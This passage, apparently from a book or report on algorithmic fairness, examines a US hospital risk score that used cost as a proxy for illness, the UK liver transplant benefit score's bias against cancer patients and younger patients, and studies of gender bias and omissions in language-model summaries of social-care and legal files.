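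But costs depend on how much care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients. Less of the spending on them went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

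A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score. Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,500 a year to a white patient's costs and $2,000 to a Black patient's. If the hospital enrols everyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000, a white patient qualifies with four illnesses and a Black patient needs five. If it doubles the cut-off to $20,000, they need eight and ten. Moving the cut-off changes how many people get into the programme, but no single cut-off gives equally ill patients the same access.

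The real gap was about this size. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and other measurements also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

To estimate how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year that the model was predicting, which nobody knows in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the gap, and is probably higher than any real score could achieve.

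An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the fault, because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs, and the model passed that test.

### Changing the target variable

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. They used the same method each time, without race as an input, and changed only the target variable. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

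| Target variable | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The models were fairly similar in how well they found expensive or ill patients, but the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubled from the first model to the last. A hospital could defend using any of the three. Care management is partly meant to save money, which is a reason to look for expensive patients. But the evidence suggests that these programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while spending more on primary care and help at home. That would be a reason to predict avoidable costs or illness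 instead.

Even the last model doesn't predict who would benefit most from a nurse. Like the hospitals, the researchers assume that the people with the greatest needs would benefit most. The count of chronic conditions also depends on diagnoses, so it probably misses some illness among people who rarely see a doctor.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers suggested keeping the data and training process but predicting a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test was a first step, and the researchers hoped a future version of the product would include the improvement.

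### What doctors did with the score

UnitedHealth objected that the score was only one of many pieces of information hospitals were meant to use, along with the doctor's knowledge of the patient. This defence, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, resembles SCHUFA's claim that its customers made the decisions. The hospital's records allow a rough test of UnitedHealth's defence, because doctors were asked to consider most of the patients the rule put forward.

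The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with several ways of choosing the same number of patients:

| Method of selection | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
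| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. That may overstate the correction, since chance could easily produce the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%. The patients who enrolled also had no more chronic conditions than patients picked at random from those with similar scores would have had.

These figures reflect more than the doctors' judgment. Enrolment also depended on the patient's clinic and insurance, people in nursing homes could not take part, and some patients may have declined. Even scoring above the automatic cut-off did not guarantee enrolment. The programme enrolled only 1.3% of the sample, so more than half of the patients above the cut-off cannot have joined.

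Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County compensated for many wrong scores, apparently because the call or the family's records gave them a reason for concern. Doctors had medical records too, but the fault in the hospital risk score was harder to notice in a single case. A doctor with a Black patient at the 70th percentile saw a plausible score that probably predicted cost correctly. The doctor would have needed data on thousands of other people to learn that the patient was sicker than white patients with the same score.

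### Can scientists leave the values to someone else?

UnitedHealth also said, correctly, that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost". This raises the question of whether a supplier of predictions has to do more than make them accurate. Philosophers of science argued over a version of this question in the 1950s.

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concludes that making ethical judgments is part of a scientist's work.

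Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the premise and argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. If a doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey, the same evidence may justify one injection and not the other.

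Suppose that the batch is safe with a probability of 99%. Count the benefit of a safe injection as 1, the harm of infecting a child as 1,000 and the harm of infecting a monkey as 10. The expected value of each injection is:

Child: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

Monkey: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89

The vet should use the vaccine, but the doctor should not. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them, whereas both can use the 99% figure. Confining a model to the inputs of a rule follows the same reasoning.

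Rudner had already answered this objection in 1953. A scientist who reports a probability of 99% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. That hypothesis may also be wrong, so she still has to judge whether the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey replies that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is not a scientist's job either. But he considers Rudner's objection one of the most serious to his own view, and he admits that such difficulties may show his view to be wrong, although he thinks they would not show Rudner's to be right. His reply leaves it rather unclear what a scientist is doing when she writes "99%" in a report that other people will rely on.

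In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) extends the argument to earlier stages of research. She argues that scientists risk harmful errors when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, before they accept a hypothesis or report a probability. One of her examples is a 1978 Dow Chemical study on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists classified the same rat liver slides for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

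A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to unnecessary regulation, while calling them all harmless may expose the public to more dioxin. Hiding the dose from pathologists would help only partly, because higher doses cause other liver damage that they can see on the slides. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. A regulator who receives only the final tumour rates cannot weigh risks that, as Douglas puts it, were "never brought to the light of public decision-making".

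Philosophers still disagree about whether this defeats Jeffrey. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have not refuted him. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, answer another defence of value-free science by arguing that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Jeffrey could say that the pathologists should report how likely each growth is to be cancerous, which would give regulators more information than a four-to-three vote. But the pathologists would still have to choose the categories and decide which slides were good enough to count, and they could hardly attach a probability to every such choice.

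### The choice before the cut-off

The hospital score presents a simpler problem for Jeffrey's division of labour. The manufacturer predicted cost accurately and left the hospital to choose its own cut-offs for extra care, as Jeffrey would want. But the manufacturer had already made a value judgement by ranking people by expected cost, which gives priority to those on whom the health system tends to spend more. The hospital accepted that judgement along with the score, whether or not anyone there had discussed it.

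Rudner's argument does not cover the choice of target. Some philosophers had argued that scientists make value judgments when they decide which problem to study. The usual reply was that such decisions come before science and are not part of its method, and Rudner thought the original argument too weak to rely on. That may be right for a theory of scientific method. But control over a decision depends on who chooses the target and whether the people responsible for the decision understand that choice, much more than on whether making it counts as science.

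Jeffrey's example works because the doctor and the vet both want to know whether the vaccine contains live virus. An accurate answer to a different question might not help either of them. His division of labour can therefore leave the values to the decision-maker only if the decision-maker also chooses what to predict. Deciding how many years of survival the British score for donor livers should count is a similar choice.

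Cost was an understandable choice. Obermeyer says in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that it is an efficient summary of people's health needs and is available in many datasets without cleaning. It was also standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used scores by how well they predicted cost. Hospitals could probably have found out what the score predicted, but they had little reason to suspect that predicting cost would disadvantage Black patients.

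### A fault that researchers could measure and repair

The case also supports the use of fixed scores. The model treated every patient's data the same way, and the hospital had kept the scores along with later costs and illnesses. The researchers could therefore measure the bias, trace it to the target variable and test a remedy. If each doctor had chosen patients without a score, the same bias might have existed, but the researchers would have had no target variable to examine. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors is also harder than retraining a model. Obermeyer told Scientific American, "It's worth remembering that humans are biased, too." Bias in a language model's summaries may be harder to repair, because a summary has no single target variable to replace.

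A fixed score makes such a discovery possible, but only if someone investigates. The researchers needed patients' medical records and the model's inputs, predictions and target. They describe this access as rare because companies usually keep their models secret. They also needed a measure of health separate from cost, which meant deciding what the score should have predicted. The hospital could have changed its cut-offs the next day, but only the manufacturer could change what the score predicted.

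The day after the study appeared in October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the score was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed the score, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", and Obermeyer said the problem was not limited to one algorithm or company.

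### American rules on such scores

Federal rules later tried to give hospitals more information about the scores they use. From January 2025, certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 items of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these items, including the tool's developer, funding, known limits, validation and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds the tool's output, its intended use and descriptions of the training data.

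Such a record might have helped. A buyer who read that the tool predicted cost but was meant to find the sickest patients would have had a reason to ask how well cost tracked illness. But the record alone would not have been enough to answer that question, which required comparing predicted costs with patients' actual health.

In December 2025, ONC, the federal office for health information technology, proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider deregulation. In a February 2026 letter about the plan, the California Attorney General's office compared the information to a nutrition label.

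ONC argued that the changes would reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 ONC had proposed to remove. But the rule still ends the disclosure requirement for predictive tools, as *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms. The rule takes effect around the end of 2026. Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they buy a score, although small hospitals may have little power to insist on it.

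A separate federal rule from 2024 prohibits discrimination in the use of tools that support decisions about patients' care. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule covers software as well as paper flowcharts for sorting patients by urgency. In October 2025 a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the rest, including the section on decision tools, remains in force, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register. Hospitals therefore remain responsible for discrimination in their use of a score, even though the software's developer will no longer have to tell them what the score predicts.

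## The British score that ranks patients for donor livers

As with the American hospital score, somebody had to choose what the British score for donor livers should predict. In this case, a public body made the choice openly.

NHS Blood and Transplant runs organ donation in the UK. Until 2018 it offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. In November 2014 a working group recommended allocating livers by what NHS Blood and Transplant calls transplant benefit, the difference between how long a patient can expect to live with a particular liver and how long without a transplant. The National Liver Offering Scheme began doing this on 20 March 2018. According to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, about 700 people are on the waiting list, and 69 died in one year before they could get a liver.

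### How the score ranks patients

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper by the organisation's statisticians, defines the Transplant Benefit Score as a subtraction:

score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years. The score is in days, so it cannot exceed 1,826, the number of days in five years. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) count 21 measurements of the patient and seven of the donor in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The patient measurements include age, type of liver disease, blood tests and, for people with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. Transplant centres supply this information and have to keep it up to date.

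When a liver becomes available, a computer ranks the patients whose blood group and weight are compatible with the donor's. The centre treating the patient at the top gets the first offer. If it declines, the liver goes to the next patient on the ranking. The centre can't normally give the liver to another of its own patients instead. There is no fixed cut-off, so whether a score of 1,000 days is enough depends on who else is waiting.

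The score doesn't decide every transplant. Patients in immediate danger come first. A random draw then sends about one in ten of the remaining livers to patients with conditions, such as intractable itching, whose severity the usual blood tests don't measure. When a donor has died because their heart stopped, rather than from brain death, the liver goes to a transplant centre, which picks the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 2,389 livers reached patients through the scored part of the scheme between March 2018 and September 2025. That is a little over a third of the 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the same period.

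### Five years or a lifetime

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 more years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 more year without and 14 with. Real predictions average over many possible outcomes, but fixed numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Gain counted over five years | 5 − 3 = 2 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |
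| Gain counted over a lifetime | 35 − 3 = 32 years | 14 − 1 = 13 years |

With the five-year limit, the 65-year-old gets the liver, even though the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as much over a lifetime. The limit caps the survival counted after a transplant at five years for both patients, so their ranking depends only on how soon each would die without one.

The five-year order may be the better one. If a second suitable liver arrives in two years, giving the first to the 65-year-old saves both patients, while if the 30-year-old gets the first, the 65-year-old dies after a year. But if no second liver arrives in time, the two patients live 17 years between them under the five-year order and 36 under the lifetime order. A sensible ranking depends partly on how likely the younger patient is to get a later offer. The subtraction leaves that out because it compares a transplant now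 with no transplant at all.

The limit came from the available data. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five years of data were readily available and longer-term data were not, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The original model of survival after a transplant used data on operations from 2006 to 2012. The statisticians extracted the records in July 2014, so only patients who had their transplant before July 2009 could have been followed for five full years.

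A patient group objected to the limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began, and its description of the problem was essentially correct. It wrote that counting only five years underestimates what younger patients gain, and that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else.

### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The scheme has a good case, judged by its own aims. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the scheme's designers chose the score. They built one model to predict survival on the waiting list and another to predict survival after a transplant. They then simulated offering livers to a separate group of patients based on either model alone or on the difference between the two predictions. Using the difference gave the best results for deaths and life-years.

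Allen and colleagues then compared real patients before and after the change. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

This comparison can't separate the effect of the score from that of offering livers nationally, the other big change in 2018. A very ill patient in a region with few donors would have gained from a national list under almost any ranking by need, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list explains some of the improvement. They also point out that, with the five-year limit, predicted survival after a transplant is about four and a half years for most groups of patients, so this half of the subtraction hardly affects the order. If so, the scheme works mainly as a measure of need, although its designers gave benefit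 after the transplant as the reason for adopting it.

The scheme's later results are less favourable than those from its first two years. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Ninety Month Review* (October 2025). Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The two-year figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has ranged from 9% to 14% since. Some years under the scheme were clearly better than those under the old system, but the worst were no better, and the pandemic makes the years hard to compare. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

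### Cancer that seemed to lengthen life

Attia and colleagues tested the score on simulated patients with chronic liver disease, adding liver cancer and leaving everything else the same. Adding a small tumour or several tumours roughly doubled predicted survival without a transplant, and adding a large one raised it by about half, though one would expect cancer to shorten it. The score falls as predicted survival without a transplant rises, so adding cancer reduced a patient's chance of an offer.

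The same pattern appeared among real patients. In the first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, people with cancer rarely got a liver through the score. They were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the list because they died or deteriorated.

The cause seems to be how the statisticians divided the data. They fitted one model to 660 complete records of patients with cancer and another to 3,859 of patients without it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger, or healthier in other ways. The figures in the methods paper support only the second explanation. The cancer patients' median age was 58, five years older than that of the other patients, but their median level of bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood as the liver fails, was much lower (21 against 57). So the cancer model was fitted to people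 whose livers were mostly still working, and was then used to score people with cancer whose livers were failing.

Two less obvious choices also mattered. The first was the reference year used in the models. The original version treated cancer patients who joined the list after 2012 as though they had joined in 2009, and everyone else as though they had joined in 2006. The statisticians later found that predicted survival varied greatly with the year they picked. The second choice was to count survival over five years. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so there was little data on survival without a transplant in years three to five, particularly for people with cancer.

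*The Lancet*, which had published the findings, printed an exchange of letters about them in July 2023. A reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of the responses. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also stressed that deaths on the waiting list had fallen. Qu and Schmelzle wrote that MELD, the severity score used in the United States, also has difficulties with cancer patients. Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) replied to the critics in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*.

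Raj and colleagues may be right that some cancer patients should rank lower, but their argument doesn't explain why a tumour should make someone live longer while waiting. The return of a cancer after a transplant affects only the predicted survival after the transplant. Differences in liver measurements can't explain it either, because the simulated patients had the same measurements with and without cancer.

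### Older patients move ahead

Several of the same researchers examined age in a 2024 study. They took the ages and blood results of people assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, added representative synthetic data, and calculated how the score would rank these patients. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list.

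| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD is a British measure of the severity of liver disease based on a few blood tests, and patients normally need at least 49 to join the waiting list. The two age groups were equally ill by this measure and by two versions of MELD, but the older group's median ranking score was almost twice as high. Three quarters of the older patients had a ranking score above 1,116, compared with fewer than a quarter of the younger ones. Some older patients could have a UKELD below 49 and still rank high enough to be likely to get an offer, while many younger ones needed a UKELD above 60.

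Because of the limit, predicted survival with a transplant differed by only 26 days, so almost the whole difference in scores came from predicted survival without one. The two sides disagree about that second prediction. If older people with the same blood results do die much sooner, it is right for the score to rank them as more urgent. The researchers give some support for this, noting that death rates on the list became equal across age groups after the scheme began, which suggests that older patients had been at greater risk before. But they also warn that biases in the waiting-list data may distort the predictions. For years, doctors had tended to transplant patients when they became most ill, so the records don't show how long those patients would have lived without a new liver. The original model's statisticians tried to correct for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who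 were still waiting, but the correction depends on good information about which patients were similar.

The study reports that livers moved from younger to older recipients after 2018. The median age of adults joining the waiting list was 55 in the year before the scheme and has stayed between 54 and 56 since, so an ageing list can't explain the shift. According to the BBC, younger people now wait 156 days longer on average than people over 60. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* puts the earlier gap at around 40 days, for patients aged 26 to 39. NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. A scheme can prevent deaths overall even if some groups wait longer.

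### Why the published formula did not reveal its effects

All of this happened even though the formula was public and could be analyzed. The score uses a standard kind of regression, and the methods paper prints tables of its coefficients. But the coefficients are hard to interpret, even for a doctor. In the original model for patients without cancer, age has a hazard ratio of 0.85. On its own, this would mean that older patients are less likely to die on the list, but the score as a whole predicts the opposite. The methods paper warns against interpreting a factor by itself if it also appears in combination with others.

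The cancer fault was even harder to find this way, because each of the two models could look reasonable on its own. Somebody had to run the same patient through both to see it. The five-year limit is part of the target variable, not a coefficient. Narayanan and colleagues observe that public explanations of the scheme concentrated on the list of measurements, although the target variable often matters more for fairness. They add that even the 2024 paper by the scheme's developers mentions the limit but not that it disadvantages younger patients.

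In November 2023, the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who had learned of the score by accident. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, her liver doctors knew little about the score, and the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. She then found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the *Lancet* findings on cancer, and his team. She entered her own details, changed the inputs and saw how much age mattered. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest that this is a slight overstatement.

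### Who could change the ranking

Doctors could not override a patient's score, and patients could not appeal against it. Britain's National Appeals Panel for liver transplants considers whether someone who doesn't meet the usual criteria may join the waiting list, not whether a patient's score should change. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, and four votes in favour are enough. Between 2011 and 2020 the panel approved 128 of 149 appeals. Some approvals put patients on the list for those in immediate danger, but a patient approved for the ordinary list gets no extra priority. Of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 23 did not get a transplant, most often because their condition worsened while they waited.

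Doctors have had more freedom to choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts stopped, which account for about a quarter of transplants. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) calls these livers a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease often diagnosed in fairly young adults, because centres could use them to help patients whom the score disadvantages. The charity represents people with the disease, so it has an interest in keeping this arrangement. Still, the arrangement gives doctors real control, which they have only because the score's designers left some livers outside the ranking.

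Officials can also suspend the ranking, as they did from 27 March to 9 July 2020, when the pandemic made it more practical for centres to give a liver to any urgent patient.

Most of the remaining control belongs to committees. A monitoring committee reviews the scheme's results, and the Liver Advisory Group, a body of specialists and officials, can have the model revised. The monitoring committee noticed that few cancer patients were getting offers, and in November 2019, 20 months after the launch, the advisory group set up a team to investigate. The team ran 14 simulations with real patients from the scheme's first year and compared the results on deaths, total years of life and how often a cancer patient came first. How often cancer patients should come first is partly a judgement about fairness, and the team applied that judgement by choosing between statistical models. Because there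 was so little information about long waits, the team also replaced the model's survival curves with new ones estimated partly from other registries.

The revised score took effect on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch and five months before Attia and colleagues' findings appeared in print. In May 2023 officials changed it again, so that being in hospital no longer affects the score of a patient without cancer. Doctors have some choice over whether to admit a patient, as they do over the treatments that determine priority for American donor hearts, but the monitoring report doesn't give this as the reason for the change.

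By contrast, officials took only eight days to remove an untested change that had slipped into the software in September 2019 and altered which patients appeared on the ranking. The remedy for that kind of mistake is obvious, but to correct how the score accounts for cancer or age, people have to agree on what the ranking should look like and then work out which model would produce it.

### The 2025 review

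The 2022 revision kept the five-year limit. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review*, a joint submission from April 2025, seven patient groups asked NHS Blood and Transplant to reconsider both the limit and the weight given to age. They accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but wanted quality of life to count too. One patient described being too ill to work by the second year of a three-year wait. Another, who received a liver at 27, had made a plan for suicide. The groups also asked whether the 2022 change had helped people with cancer.

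An official review committee presented draft recommendations in September 2025. According to PSC Support, they would replace the score with a simpler one based on need, which could include quality of life, and would stop using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients and doctors would have a tool for calculating scores. Patients could appeal against their priority, and people with certain diagnoses would receive standard extra points.

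These proposals would give people more control over individual cases, but each has problems. The committee acknowledges that there is no validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose, and doctors' reports of symptoms would be easier to exaggerate than a blood test. If appeals succeed as often as requests for exceptions do in American heart allocation, they may mostly change the order of the queue. Narayanan and colleagues prefer collecting better data, or requiring the scheme to achieve an agreed mix of ages among recipients, to removing age, because leaving out a sensitive input often fails to remove its effect. A ranking by need alone would still put the 65-year-old in the example first, though for a reason easier to explain.

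The speed of change may matter as much as its content. PSC Support says that some changes to the scheme had still not taken effect more than five years after they were agreed, and it calls for computer systems that can keep up with the committee's decisions. In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had served on the team that revised the score and also co-wrote a report on its implausible treatment of cancer.

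## Language-model summaries in social care and asylum cases

The British liver score uses the same 28 measurements in every case, so anyone who looks at the form can see whether one is missing. A language model that summarises a case file usually has no such list. It selects which facts to include and how to word them, and the selection can differ from one file to the next.

This makes a summary harder to check than a score, which its users can compare with later outcomes. Omissions are the worst problem. A reader can check for an invented fall by searching the notes, but if the model leaves out a real fall, the reader doesn't know to look for it. The record of the decision won't reveal the omission either, because the outcome will follow from the facts listed there.

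There are still good reasons to use summaries. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) notes that care records often span decades and that people have been harmed because workers didn't know important details in them. Without a summary, workers often just skim the file. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, though it is unclear which models.

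### The same notes about a man and a woman

Rickman tested whether a model's summary of a person's needs depends on the person's gender. The test used short descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers at a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rewrite each description with only the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". A program then discarded any pair whose sentences did not match. Rickman also left out notes about domestic violence and notes that would not make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. That left 617 people with an average age of 82.

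Four models summarised both versions of each portrait at six maximum lengths. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019.

617 people × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 lengths = 29,616 summaries

That makes 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release speaks of 29,616 pairs, but this is the number of individual summaries.

Since both versions of a portrait contained the same facts, a model that ignored gender should have mentioned health problems about equally often for men and women. Llama 3 did so, while Gemma did not:

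| Number of words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma's summaries of men contained about 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health than its summaries of women. These gaps are modest, but some individual words differed much more. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" appeared 167 and 105 times. Of 19 uses of "disabled", 18 referred to men. "Despite" was more common for women (753 uses against 478), often in sentences about how well a woman managed despite her impairments.

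In one pair of summaries, a man was treated in hospital after a fall for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. In the summary of the same notes about a woman, these conditions became "health complications". Gemma also tended to begin women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes…") and men's by describing the man. Such an opening may leave less room for the person's needs in a summary of 50 or 75 tokens (a few dozen words).

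Rickman tested whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men or leaving them out for women by checking all the summaries for any of 54 medical terms that appeared in a summary but not in the original notes. The four models together produced only 18 such inventions, 11 of them about women, so most of the difference came from omission. Gemma would have done well on a test for false statements alone.

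Language models produce slightly different text on every run, so any single pair of summaries might differ by chance, and the evidence for bias comes from the totals. Rickman got similar results with about 400 invented case notes. Both newer models were small, though, and councils may now use quite different ones. The result also does not mean that Llama 3 is free of gender bias in general, since Rickman cites a study that found more of it when the model summarised Wikipedia articles.

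A council choosing between these two models in 2024 would also have been choosing how to describe women's needs, probably without knowing it. A manager who read a few dozen of Gemma's summaries might well have found them accurate. Only someone who ran the same notes through the model twice could see the bias, much as researchers exposed the fault in the British liver score by adding cancer to otherwise identical patients. Rickman has published the code for the test and recommends that regulators require such measurements.

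### One person and an eligibility test

Councils award care according to need, so the wording of a summary can greatly affect the care someone receives. One of Rickman's examples compares summaries of the same 84-year-old, who lives alone, described as a man and as a woman. The man has a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, while the woman has unspecified "limitations" but is independent and able to manage her personal care.

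In a hypothetical example, a council has a fixed rule that offers support if a summary shows at least two of three conditions. The summary is the rule's only input.

| Condition | Described as a man | Described as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Poor mobility | Yes | Not mentioned |
| No help at home | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Cannot manage personal care | Not mentioned | No |
| Result | Qualifies | Does not qualify |

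The rule treats both cases identically and correctly, yet only the man gets support. The woman's summary omits her poor mobility and her lack of help at home. Neither omission is pivotal, because adding back either fact alone would meet only one condition. She qualifies only if both are added. An auditor who changed one input at a time would conclude that neither omission mattered.

The result also depends on how the rule handles missing facts, and this one treats "not mentioned" as "no". The council could instead require the model to answer yes, no or "not stated" for each condition, and send the case to a social worker whenever an answer is missing. That would make omissions visible, but only for facts that somebody thought to ask about. One attraction of a free-text summary is that it can include unusual facts that no form asks about.

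Rickman measured wording, not awards of care, so we can't tell from the study how many women, if any, received less help than they should have. A social worker who meets a woman may notice that she can hardly walk. Rickman expects face-to-face assessments to reduce the effect of a biased summary but thinks it optimistic to expect them to remove it entirely. Care managers also use written records to judge how urgent a case is, which can affect how soon anyone visits.

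### Decisions made from summaries

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, measured whether a biased selection of facts would change a decision. They worked with the Dutch employment and benefits agency UWV and used 70 short requests, such as applications for a loan, a visa or parole, each with arguments for and against approval. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background, and had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, summarise the requests in English and Dutch. A program masked the words that revealed who the applicant was. A language model then answered yes or no based on the masked summary.

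If the models had picked less favourable facts for some groups, those groups would have had a lower chance of approval. Huijzer and Chen found little sign of this, apart from some differences by age with GPT-3.5 in English. But when the models decided directly from the full requests, both significantly favoured women, younger people and people from some backgrounds, including African Americans.

This somewhat supports letting a model summarise but not decide. The comparison slightly favours the summaries, because masking removed the applicant's gender and background before the decision, whereas the model could see them in the direct test. The requests were also only about 120 words long, which left little to omit, while Rickman's notes were 200 to 500 words long and an asylum interview transcript can exceed 50 pages. The decision-maker was a model, which might respond to wording quite differently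 from an official who can open the file.

### Summaries written for one side

A summary's content also depends on the model's instructions. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarise 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal cases and half in private disputes. Each model wrote four summaries of every judgment, one without a role and three in the role of a judge or one of the lawyers, for a total of 1,600.

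Other language models then listed the relevant facts in each judgment and checked which ones appeared in each summary. Summaries written for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes contained fewer of these facts than those written for judges or without a role, though they were no shorter. In criminal cases, o1's summaries for the defence averaged 670 words, twice the length of its summaries without a role.

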